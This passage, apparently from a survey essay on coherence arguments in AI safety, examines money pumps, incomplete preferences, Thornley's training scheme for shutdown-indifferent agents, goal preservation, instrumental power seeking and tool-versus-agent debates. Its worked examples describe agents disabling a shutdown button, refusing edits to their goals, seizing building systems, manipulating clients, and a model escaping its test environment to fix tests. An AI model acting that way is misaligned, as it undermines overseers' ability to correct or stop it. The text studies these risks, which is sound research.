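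Another objection is that the rule effectively completes her preferences. After trading A-plus for the album, she will always refuse to swap the album for the plain egg, which looks like a preference for the album. After many trades, she might have few gaps left. Thornley accepts this if "preferring" just means "reliably choosing". But how she fills a gap depends on the order of the offers. If she had started with the album, the rule would have let her swap it for the plain egg, and an observer would have concluded that she liked the egg at least as much. No single complete ranking of egg and album fits both histories, although each history fits some ranking. A utility function over whole histories would fit both, since Shah's construction fits any behaviour. She may also never receive the offers that would fill most of her gaps, whereas an agent that completed its preferences as a precaution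 would fill them all in advance.

Gaps can also make an agent miss gains. Consider an agent that likes apples and bananas, and prefers one basket to another only if it contains at least as many of both and more of one. On Monday somebody offers it three bananas for an apple. It has no preference, so it may refuse. On Tuesday it may likewise refuse three apples for a banana. Accepting both offers would have given it two more apples and two more bananas. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent's basket isn't worse than either basket it turned down. If the agent had known about both offers on Monday, it could have planned to accept them. But a consistent price would have helped it, as it would have helped Robert, because an agent that valued an apple at anything between a third of a banana and three bananas would have accepted both offers without planning.

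This objection gives a specific reason to expect training to fill gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent that constantly faces small, unforeseen trade-offs will do worse with wide gaps than without them, so training that rewards good results will tend to narrow them. The gaps needn't close completely. An agent with no preference between an apple and a banana can still accept a swap if somebody adds $10,000. Currency dealers buy at one price, sell at a slightly higher one, and refuse offers in between. An agent gains little by closing a gap once working out an exact price takes more effort than the resulting trades are worth.

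Thornley thinks that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He disputes the further claim that an agent that starts out with gaps in its preferences will later remove them because of money pumps.

### Would AI systems avoid exploitation?

The coherence argument also assumes that capable agents avoid sure losses. The philosopher Adam Bales examined this premise and the rest of the argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). He uses the summary reading of the conclusion, which treats it as a claim about how a system behaves.

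Bales points out that even Gustafsson has no full money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss, though its choices may look strange. An AI system that avoided every sure loss could therefore still lack a utility function of the standard kind.

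He then asks whether becoming immune to money pumps would be worthwhile for a system. The benefit depends on how likely anyone is to use one against it. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences and have the goods it wants. Such an exploiter could often take advantage of the system in other ways, such as by lying, making threats or knowing more about the market, and a utility function would not protect it against these.

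Immunity also has drawbacks. Teaching the system about finance might save it more money than the same effort put into making its preferences consistent. Calculating exact expected utilities is infeasible when there are too many possible states of the world. An AI that designs its own successor has a further reason to hesitate. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can give the successor consistent preferences only by changing one of these. A successor that prefers A to C will then pay to exchange C for A, and its designer will see this as paying for a worse outcome.

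As evidence that successful organisations can tolerate circular preferences, Bales cites company boards. Three directors may rank three plans as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, with one majority preferring X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition. This is weak evidence about AI, partly because boards vote to share power and would probably do so even if it cost them money. A board can also refuse to reopen a settled question, which protects it in much the same way as Thornley's rule protects the egg's owner.

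Exploiters may be a greater danger to AI systems than Bales suggests. A dean negotiates with a particular academic once, but anyone with access to a popular program can try thousands of offers on it, find a circle in its preferences and exploit it repeatedly. The program's developers would then have good reason to remove that circle, but much less reason to remove inconsistencies that nobody can profit from. The pressure to remove inconsistencies applies only to systems with preferences that their own choices can frustrate, as AI Impacts notes, so it would not apply to an image classifier.

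Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands, but that a weaker version may hold. The risk of exploitation may push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. Even then, one can predict little about a system's behaviour without knowing what its utility function is about. In his view, what the function is about may matter more than whether the system has one.

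Yudkowsky also makes a weaker version of the argument, because he accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argues that if people can't see a powerful AI making self-defeating choices, it will look coherent to them, even if it makes subtler mistakes. Another of his essays is titled "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent". But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would also seem to avoid self-defeating choices, and it has no utility function over the things it trades. Observers could detect the difference by giving copies of the agent the same offers in different orders.

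### Using gaps to make agents accept shutdown

Thornley has since tried to put incomplete preferences to use. Engineers may need to switch off an AI agent that has learned the wrong goals, but an agent that expects to achieve more in a longer run has a reason to stop them. Making the agent indifferent between a short run and a long one would be an unreliable fix because, as with the pots of money, the slightest improvement to either run would make the agent prefer it. The agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown if the long run had improved, or to seek shutdown if the short run had. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences between the two runs, it can still lack a preference after such improvements.

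In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He defines preference here by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. He argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent will maximise expected utility as if it had no influence over how long it runs.

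For example, an agent might have the unintended goal of making paperclips, and people might be about to press a button that ends its run early. Disabling the button takes effort that would otherwise produce one paperclip.

| Action | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Disable the button | 4 | 9 | 0.9 |

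An ordinary maximiser disables the button because it expects more paperclips from doing so (0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 9 = 8.5) than from leaving it alone (0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 10 = 7.5). Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities of a short or long run. It leaves the button alone because that produces more paperclips in a short run (5 rather than 4) and in a long run (10 rather than 9).

To train such an agent, engineers would let it choose between short and long runs many times and give it less reward whenever it kept choosing the same length. They would also prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices, so that it couldn't alternate and would do best by choosing at random. Thornley and his co-authors report that this works well on simple reinforcement learning agents.

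The proposal would fail if the agent later completed its preferences to protect itself from money pumps, because it would then care how long it ran. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, as the egg's owner does when she refuses to take it back without the dollar. He doesn't care whether philosophers consider this rational, as long as engineers can train an agent to do it.

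The agent might also interfere with shutdown for other reasons. One critic points out that people may get in the way of a misaligned agent's work, and that whatever it does to stop them could also prevent them from shutting it down. In the table, the agent leaves the button alone only because disabling it would leave it with one fewer paperclip. If it could make two paperclips from the button's metal, the figures in the second row would be 6 and 11, and it would take the button apart.

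## Whether greater capability makes systems pursue outcomes more strongly

An agent that dismantles its own shutdown button to make more paperclips is acting on a desire for paperclips, which did not come from coherence. An agent can be perfectly coherent and care only about making a fixed sequence of movements. Even if the threat of money pumps made every capable system coherent, something else would have to make it care about what happens in the world.

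Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) applies this to very intelligent systems too. Shah imagines an agent in which one part accurately predicts how the world will develop and how each available action would change it, but the part that chooses actions never uses these predictions. He thinks such an agent would still count as intelligent. He agrees that nobody would build one, but people's choices about what to build don't show that an intelligent agent must act on its predictions.

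He later made the same point by considering a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee everything. If capable AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But there, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies little more than that the AI's preferences aren't circular, and it would be odd to call an AI dangerous just because of that.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) tries to identify this connection.

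### Conflicts inside an agent

Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, and Grace objects that a forecast is about what is probable. Suppose that half of all robots twitch and half deliver parcels, and that pressure towards coherence turns nine in ten of the twitching robots into delivery robots. One robot in twenty still twitches, so the pressure hasn't ruled out any behaviour, but it has raised the chance that a given robot delivers parcels from 50% to 95%.

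This reply works only if there is such a pressure, and Shah's construction seems to rule one out. If every system already maximises some utility function, no system has any incoherence to correct. Grace answers that a system is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs that actually produce it, not just a function that an observer can find. So she isn't using the summary reading, but she doesn't need the full target reading either, because the preferences inside the system may conflict and may not form a single function.

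One of her examples is a program that buys a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things, or likes talking to the sales program, and on that description it has made no mistake. But suppose its choices came from three preferences: that the owner have a membership, that the membership be good, and that the owner have money. If the program weighed these differently in each comparison, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

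It is not obvious that a machine has preferences in this sense, apart from its behaviour. Grace illustrates the question with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple are enjoying each other's company. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stand still, so records of their movements would be identical. But the second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument, while the first will probably stay.

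Grace describes three routes by which such conflicts could lead to change. An agent that notices its conflict, cares about it and can alter itself may do so. The people or selection processes that produce agents may favour versions that waste less. Agents without the conflict may also outcompete agents that have it. All three routes depend on the losses the conflict causes, so they can operate even if nobody involved has heard of a coherence argument.

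She concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two routes to be similar, but a system's makers can push it in a different direction. For example, a program might value red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. This preference is odd, but it causes no conflict within the program, so the program has no reason to reform itself. Its owner has a reason to change it, though, because if he has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the program buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. Makers therefore push a system towards their own preferences, which could include a preference for systems that don't pursue anything very hard.

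Suppose an agent has no settled view of what a red ball is worth and will trade one for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it buys a red ball for fifteen and sells it for ten, it loses five blue balls. Grace expects that an agent reforming these preferences would settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It would still want both colours but would stop wasting them. Grace thinks it is much less likely to end up wanting something unrelated, like a ride on a dolphin, or one particular sequence of red and blue balls.

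An agent that wastes less effort generally has more effect. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat won't get far toward either, and a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans wastes much of its effort. So Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to pursue roughly what it pursued before, but more effectively. Shah's twitching robot should be a rare result, because few agents start out close to behaving that way. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start with more ordinary ones, such as for money, points or clicks.

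Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses, and they are weakest where the conflict is serious. For example, the couple in the second car could settle their argument by agreeing to stay at home, and the car would then travel less far than if either of them had won. Grace concedes that there may be no uniquely right way to repair incoherent preferences, and that a truly incoherent agent might have no reason of its own to want the repair. If its valuations contradict each other, some may even favour becoming less coherent.

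She also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so it can't be overwhelming. But computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer, and social animals may benefit from inconsistency, since hypocrisy can be useful.

### Weak goals and strong goals

Shah replied under Grace's essay that she had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He was arguing against the idea that a system must care about something because it is superintelligent, which he said he used to hear quite often. He thinks the argument for coherence works if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that these things are fairly simple, but this already assumes that the agent is goal-directed.

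Grace then proposed to distinguish two ways of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equates with maximising expected utility. With these terms, she restated the argument that she took Shah to be criticising:

1. There will be superintelligent machines.
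2. They will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and so to strongly have goals.
4. So there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Shah confirmed that his doubts concerned the claim that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals. He thought they probably will, but that it depends on how people build them. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems that don't care about anything, and he thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, a large language model of the time, cared about anything. He accepted that weak goals give a reason for reform, but did not know how strong the effect is.

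By the end of the exchange, Grace and Shah agreed on most of this. Grace pictured a scale of goal-directedness with a force that pushes systems up it. The force is probably absent at the very bottom. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or only when the system is already close to the top, and neither claimed to know which. Grace then wrote an AI Impacts page, which Shah approved, claiming only that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it is slightly goal-directed to begin with.

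The pressure to fix a fault may be too weak to produce a change. If the gym program wastes a dollar a week, and finding and repairing the fault would cost $100, the repair would take nearly two years to pay for itself.

Ngo thought the discussion had skipped explaining what it means for a real system to be an expected utility maximiser internally. Grace tries to explain in a footnote what counts as a preference, but she describes a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is still a fact about behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people obviously have something like health, but the theorems wouldn't show how to find a real person's number of points, or whether there is one.

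The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors do best when they set priorities by such a number, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about setting priorities, but he thought that trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would distract someone from how cells and tissues work. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake by neglecting concepts, instincts and desires.

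His objection is slightly weaker now than it was in 2021, because researchers have since found planned routes inside small game-playing networks and edited them. But they haven't found sets of preferences inside a language model that would let them count the conflicts between those preferences, so the pressure Grace describes is still hard to measure in the systems that matter most.

### Training on later results

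Training is the most likely source of weak goals, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2026 comment on Shah's old post. Suppose that an agent's circular preferences lead it to pay three pennies to trade away an apple and get it back. One could describe the agent as liking circular histories, but reinforcement learning usually rewards agents based on later outcomes, so circular strategies do badly. Yudkowsky thinks that training would therefore strongly suppress a preference for circular histories, just as evolution has selected against animals that waste energy.

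A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that an agent goes round the circle with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise keeps its apple, and that training scores it by the pennies it has gained or lost. The circle scores −3 and keeping the apple scores 0. In simple policy-gradient training, the average change in θ at each step is

learning rate · p(1 − p) · (score for the circle − score for keeping the apple).

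If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.4, θ changes by 0.4 · 0.25 · (−3) = −0.3, and the probability of going round the circle falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. After many steps it is close to zero. But if the score depends only on whether the agent has an apple at the end, both courses score the same, and θ doesn't change on average. If the opportunity arises in only one training run in a thousand, the average change is a thousandth as large. Training should therefore remove circles that lower the score, in the situations it covers.

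Yudkowsky cited that year's intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of what such training produces. He thinks less coherent systems could not have carried it out.

One reply divided the argument into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, which needs its own justification. The second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek things that are useful for most goals, such as resources and its own continued operation. Competence alone isn't enough to produce this behavior, because an agent that only wants to ignore the future and act at random from moment to moment can do so perfectly without acquiring anything.

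The reply's author thought that training was a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, and expected powerful future systems to care about almost nothing else, but criticised Yudkowsky for tending to assume this in his earlier work without arguing for it. No theorem rules out capable systems that don't work this way, which may matter to anyone trying to build one. Others in the discussion disputed whether the term "coherence argument" covers the claim about training. Whatever the term covers, the two parts of the argument need different evidence. Whether an agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources is partly a mathematical question, whereas whether AI systems will care about outcomes depends on what developers do and what their methods produce.

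Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a current training method, fits Yudkowsky's description well. A program checks the result of a task, for example by running tests on code the model has written, and training strengthens whatever steps led to a pass. This selects for effectiveness over the length of a task. It doesn't follow that the model cares about anything after the task, or that it aims to pass, since reward can shape a system without becoming its goal.

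Training on results can also produce a tendency to gain resources in a system that has no goal concerning them. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that a highly skilled system can stay within narrow limits, as a chess program does when it considers only legal moves. But an earlier commenter under Shah's post imagined how training could take such a program beyond those limits. Suppose the program learns how widely to search, and a very wide search early in the game uses up the computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free some, which lets the chess program search further and win more often. Training then strengthens the tendency to search widely at the start.

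Nothing in the chess program represents the other programs or the memory they use. On the summary reading, "it gets more memory by having other programs shut down" would fairly describe the program, but on the target reading it has no such aim. A memory limit would prevent the problem in chess. The commenter's example is hypothetical, though an evolutionary algorithm for tic-tac-toe reportedly learned to request a board so large that its competitors crashed.

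Competition is the third of Grace's routes, and a participant in the 2026 discussion illustrated its limits with a school class that runs a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care about pretend money but enjoy making prices hit funny numbers such as 666, so anyone who wanted profits could easily make them. Another participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money and that more consistent traders would then dominate the market. Both may be right, because losing pretend money would reduce the pupils' influence on prices without changing what they enjoy. Similarly, AI systems that care little about outcomes would lose influence only if developers and customers stopped paying for them.

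*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument from selection. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In its thought experiment, AI systems in a sealed box make the kind of open-ended intellectual progress that human civilisation has made over centuries. Their training on human text might influence them at first, but the process that selects for good consequences would gradually dilute this influence until everything in the box came from that selection. According to the essay, language models could probably never do such work, so its conclusion isn't a forecast about them. The essay also assumes that nothing inside the box would sustain the original habits. Human societies have been through centuries of selection by results, and they still contain many people who keep promises to their own disadvantage.

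People who care about outcomes usually care about other things too. According to *Foom and doom 2*, Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to behave by default like a pure consequentialist, which cares only about outcomes. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never said this about all of a superintelligence's preferences. An impure consequentialist, which also cares about other things, might want parcels at the dock but not want to lie to get them there. It would still have a reason to acquire resources, but it would reject some ways of getting them.

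### Whether a system would keep its goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't predict which goals AI systems will have. It also doesn't support the idea that intelligence by itself makes an agent care about outcomes. If knowledge and goals can vary independently, then Shah's agent, which foresees everything and acts on none of it, is possible as an extreme case.

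Bostrom also argued that an agent will usually try to keep its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve its present ones. This claim uses the target reading. For example, suppose a warehouse robot that maximises the number of parcels it delivers could edit its utility function to value hours in the charging dock instead. Bostrom's argument implies that the robot would usually avoid this edit, because it would deliver fewer parcels afterwards.

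| Choice | Parcels delivered tomorrow | Hours in the dock tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 100 | 2 |
| Edit the function | 0 | 24 |

The edit loses the robot 100 parcels if judged by its present function, but gains it 22 hours if judged by the function it would have afterwards. The robot's design determines which function it uses. Shah's post cites Daniel Dewey's argument that the familiar problems with systems that tamper with their own reward arise when a system judges a change by the standard it will have afterwards, and disappear if it uses the standard it has before the change. A planner that uses its present standard keeps its goals, provided that its model covers its own code and editing that code is among its options. A chess engine doesn't face this choice because it can't choose to edit its code.

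*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals for this reason. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take a required means to a goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but a robot that takes whichever action scores highest by its current utility function will refuse the edit whether or not accepting it would be irrational. The argument matters more for agents that can choose their goals for reasons, as people perhaps can. If greater capability brought this ability, a capable system might drop a goal after thinking about it, although Bostrom's thesis gives no reason to expect this.

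An AI that judges every change by its current utility function may still have a reason to edit that function if others can see the result. In 2020, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued that an AI could become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail by changing its utility function. Omohundro had already mentioned one such case in 2008, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

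Suppose an agent has goods worth 10 to it and a rival can seize 6 of them. Retaliation would cost the agent 3 and the rival 8. After a theft, the agent has 4 if it does nothing and 1 if it retaliates, so it does nothing, and a rival who knows this will steal. If the agent edits its utility function to value revenge at more than 3, it will retaliate after a theft, leaving the thief 2 worse off than before stealing. A rival who can read the new function therefore leaves the goods alone, and the agent keeps its 10, which is better than 4 even by its old function.

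The edit is risky if the rival might not notice it. If the rival reads the function with probability q and steals otherwise, the agent can expect 10q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 + 9q. This is more than 4 when q is above one third.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think this conflicts with a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because the agent's intelligence would affect which goals it ends up with. They suggest that advanced systems in very competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. They don't think this weakens the case that advanced AI is dangerous, and an agent that wants revenge for its own sake doesn't seem safer.

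Whether the agent's utility function has changed depends on the reading. On the target reading it has, because the edit changed the stored function. On the summary reading it has not, because the agent's policy was always to edit itself and then punish thieves, and a single function over histories fits all of this behaviour. The agent might also get the same protection without editing itself, by using a device that retaliates automatically and that the rival can inspect.

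### From useful means to pursued means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad says people use this claim to support two steps in the usual argument that AI could disempower humanity. The first is that AI systems will seek power, because power is valuable for many goals. The second is that alignment is difficult, because it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

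Thorstad points out that Bostrom's own statement of the claim contains an inference: because attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The premise can be true even if the conclusion is false. More money would help most people with most of their aims, but few people rob banks, and many turn down better-paid jobs. An agent may lose more by pursuing something useful than it would gain, have an easier way to achieve its goal, or object to the pursuit on other grounds.

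Suppose a delivery robot gets 97 per cent of its parcels to the dock on time, and would get 99 per cent there if it took control of the building's lifts. If it tries to take control and fails, the engineers switch it off and it delivers nothing. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, it would deliver on average 0.95 · 99, or about 94 per cent, so it should leave the lifts alone even though controlling them would help. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 2 per cent.

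The best answer to Thorstad is that greater capability can change this calculation. If a more capable robot would fail only 1 per cent of the time, trying would deliver 98 per cent on average, so the robot will take over the lifts without any change in its goals. Training that grades results would strengthen this habit if such attempts succeed in the training environment. Bostrom's conclusion then follows for the systems that worry him most, those that choose by outcomes and are capable enough to use such means with little risk or effort.

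But greater capability also reduces the need for extra means. If the better robot delivers 98.5 per cent on time without the lifts, a 1 per cent chance of failure is too high again, and the attempt is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.5 per cent. The answer is therefore strongest for open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, where more resources nearly always help, and weaker for tasks that a system can almost complete with what it already has. It also depends on the robot comparing plans by their results and considering a takeover of the lifts as one of those plans. A robot that has only learned good routes to the dock will not try to take over the lifts, however safe the attempt becomes.

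## The case that capable systems can remain weakly motivated

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a system could be very good at bringing about an outcome without pursuing it as thoroughly as an expected utility maximiser would. For example, a delivery robot could be the best on sale without ever considering taking over the building's lifts. This is a general objection to the usual argument for AI catastrophe, which assumes that superhuman systems will pursue their goals about as thoroughly as a maximiser would.

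Her claim concerns the target reading. Weakly motivated systems have no single target that governs everything they do, including how widely they search for ways to achieve a goal. They still have utility functions on the summary reading, because some function over histories fits any behaviour.

### Systems that push without searching

Grace calls a machine a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal but doesn't maximise a utility function. By this standard every real agent is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do. Pseudo-agents range from a plain thermostat to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. A thermostat that also controls the windows falls between them, close to the plain one.

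Weak pseudo-agents make some outcome much more likely but resemble maximisers even less than people do. For example, they may not look for new ways to bring the outcome about, or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines a system made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as a rule to move north when its body is in the hallway. With the right rules, it could tidy a house reliably. If somebody moved the laundry basket to another room, the system might drop the socks where the basket used to be, because it follows its rules rather than looking for the basket.

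Such a system also has no tendency to become more coherent, unless its rules happen to make it think about improving itself. Grace argued in 2021 that an agent with conflicting aims has a reason to reform itself, but nothing in this system could notice a conflict.

Even a system that tries to reform itself may not get closer to maximising anything. In another of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to that of pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that useless repairs like this are rarer than useful ones, but doesn't know. Useless repairs would matter little to a system that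 made thousands of repairs quickly and stopped only when it found nothing left to fix. They matter more if people decide when and how a system changes.

Grace guessed in 2022 that ordinary training produces something closer to the if-then system than to a maximiser. Training can produce more than reflexes even in small networks, since some learned to plan in Sokoban, but they plan only how to move boxes on a board.

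### What buyers would pay for

Buyers have a reason to want goal-directed systems, because they can then name an objective and leave the system to work out the steps. But they can't specify exactly what they want. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous, Grace argues, then systems somewhat like maximisers will cause smaller unwelcome surprises, and buyers will pay to avoid these. She therefore expects the most profitable systems to stop well short of maximisation. Suppose a shopkeeper can choose between three programs for ordering stock:

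| How the program orders stock | Gain to the shop | Damage to the shop | Damage to others | Net gain to the shop | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed rules | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Looks for new suppliers and haggles | 18 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Tries anything that might raise profit | 25 | 14 | 20 | 11 | −9 |

The shopkeeper chooses the second program, which searches more than is best for everyone but much less than the third. Grace also expects the market to settle above the level that is best for society, since some of the damage falls on other people. As minor evidence that buyers value restraint, she mentions that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unexpected ways.

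In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects the market to favour much more agency. The essay replies to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed building AI systems as tools. A tool in his sense works out which action would maximise some quantity and displays the answer, whereas an agent also takes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes rather than the driver's decisions, so tricking the driver into taking the recommended route would not raise its score.

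Gwern's economic argument is that people slow the machine down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice, just as someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination.

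The other argument is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Gwern's arguments are good reasons to expect AI systems that act, but weak pseudo-agents act too. The tidying robot picks up a sock without asking anyone. The choices that make a system learn faster, such as which photographs to study next, don't require it to have any goal beyond the task. The arguments therefore count heavily against systems that only answer questions, and much less against systems that act within limits.

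A tool might also recommend becoming an agent, though its owner would still have to agree. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan within its owner's resources should count itself among those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that laboratories are building agents because users want them. It also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as they are trained to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1, a model that broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The model was clearly looking for unplanned means, which weak pseudo-agents don't do, but this doesn't show that it cared about anything once the task was over.

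### Tasks that nobody knows how to do

A system made of reflexes can only do what its reflexes cover. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that an AI could drive a car without being dangerous. But they argue that a system that reliably achieves an objective humanity as a whole currently can't achieve must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways of doing so. They expect most of these ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people, whether or not the system maximises a utility function.

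Competition also makes objectives harder to achieve. An AI that places advertisements cleverly might win an election without doing anything dangerous, but Jenner and Treutlein point out that it would face a harder task if the other party had a powerful AI too. They also don't expect Grace's cautious buyers to prevent disaster. People won't knowingly build a system that will do great harm, but they might fail to notice the harm, or their methods might work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

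Their point about novelty is correct, so weak pseudo-agents in Grace's sense can't do such work by themselves. Whether the new methods are dangerous depends on where the system searches for them. A program that searches for mathematical proofs may find one that no human would have thought of, but like a chess engine, it considers nothing outside its subject. A system that aims to prevent all diseases, Jenner and Treutlein's example, would have to consider other people, because prevention involves hospitals, governments and patients who refuse treatment.

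They concede that it should be possible to build systems that pursue such aims safely, but say nobody yet knows how. They also admit that they are relying on intuition about how difficult the most important tasks are.

### Capability from many services

A society could do almost anything with AI even if no single AI system had broad aims. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform some type of task. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can keep growing and improving without any single system that improves itself. The collection can supply agents, but its progress doesn't depend on them.

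One of Drexler's examples is a translation program, which may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well but still has only the task of translating. He also argues that systems that each maximise something need not maximise anything as a group. Bales's company directors are a small example of this.

Drexler argues that whether an AI adviser has a reason to manipulate its client depends on what training rewards. Suppose the adviser describes two investments: A, which will earn 5, and B, which will earn 8. If training rewards the adviser according to what the client earns, tricking the client into switching from A to B raises its reward by 3. If training instead scores its forecast for each investment against what that investment actually earns, the trick doesn't raise its reward. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

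In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect intelligent machines to have drives because every intelligence they have known came from evolution. An animal that doesn't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so all its abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. Training selects network weights for their performance on tasks, regardless of whether a particular system continues to exist. He thinks the default result is "responsive agency", where a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, with the narrow and temporary targets of AI systems. He says a language model will sit idle indefinitely if nobody prompts it.

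This is a good argument against assuming that a language model has a survival instinct, but a weaker one against the worry that training on results will teach systems to acquire useful means, since that requires no such instinct. Drexler accepts in a footnote that goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour can arise from reinforcement learning with interaction, imitation of human behaviour, designs that maintain goals over time, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks that developers can deal with it more easily than they could with drives that were part of intelligence itself. But these conditions aren't rare, since developers train agents on human text and then by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and compete to sell them.

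Drexler proposes dividing large undertakings the way organisations do. Some systems produce alternative plans, people choose between them with the help of systems that evaluate the plans, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. He thinks this can work at any level of capability, but he doesn't claim it removes every risk, and he leaves the detailed design to later work.

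Some customers who want money, and don't care which service earns it, would still pay a lot for an agent that could be left to earn it alone. Jenner and Treutlein add that an AI and the people who carry out its plans can together form a goal-directed system, and their argument about strange new methods applies to that system too.

### Local aims and fixed goals

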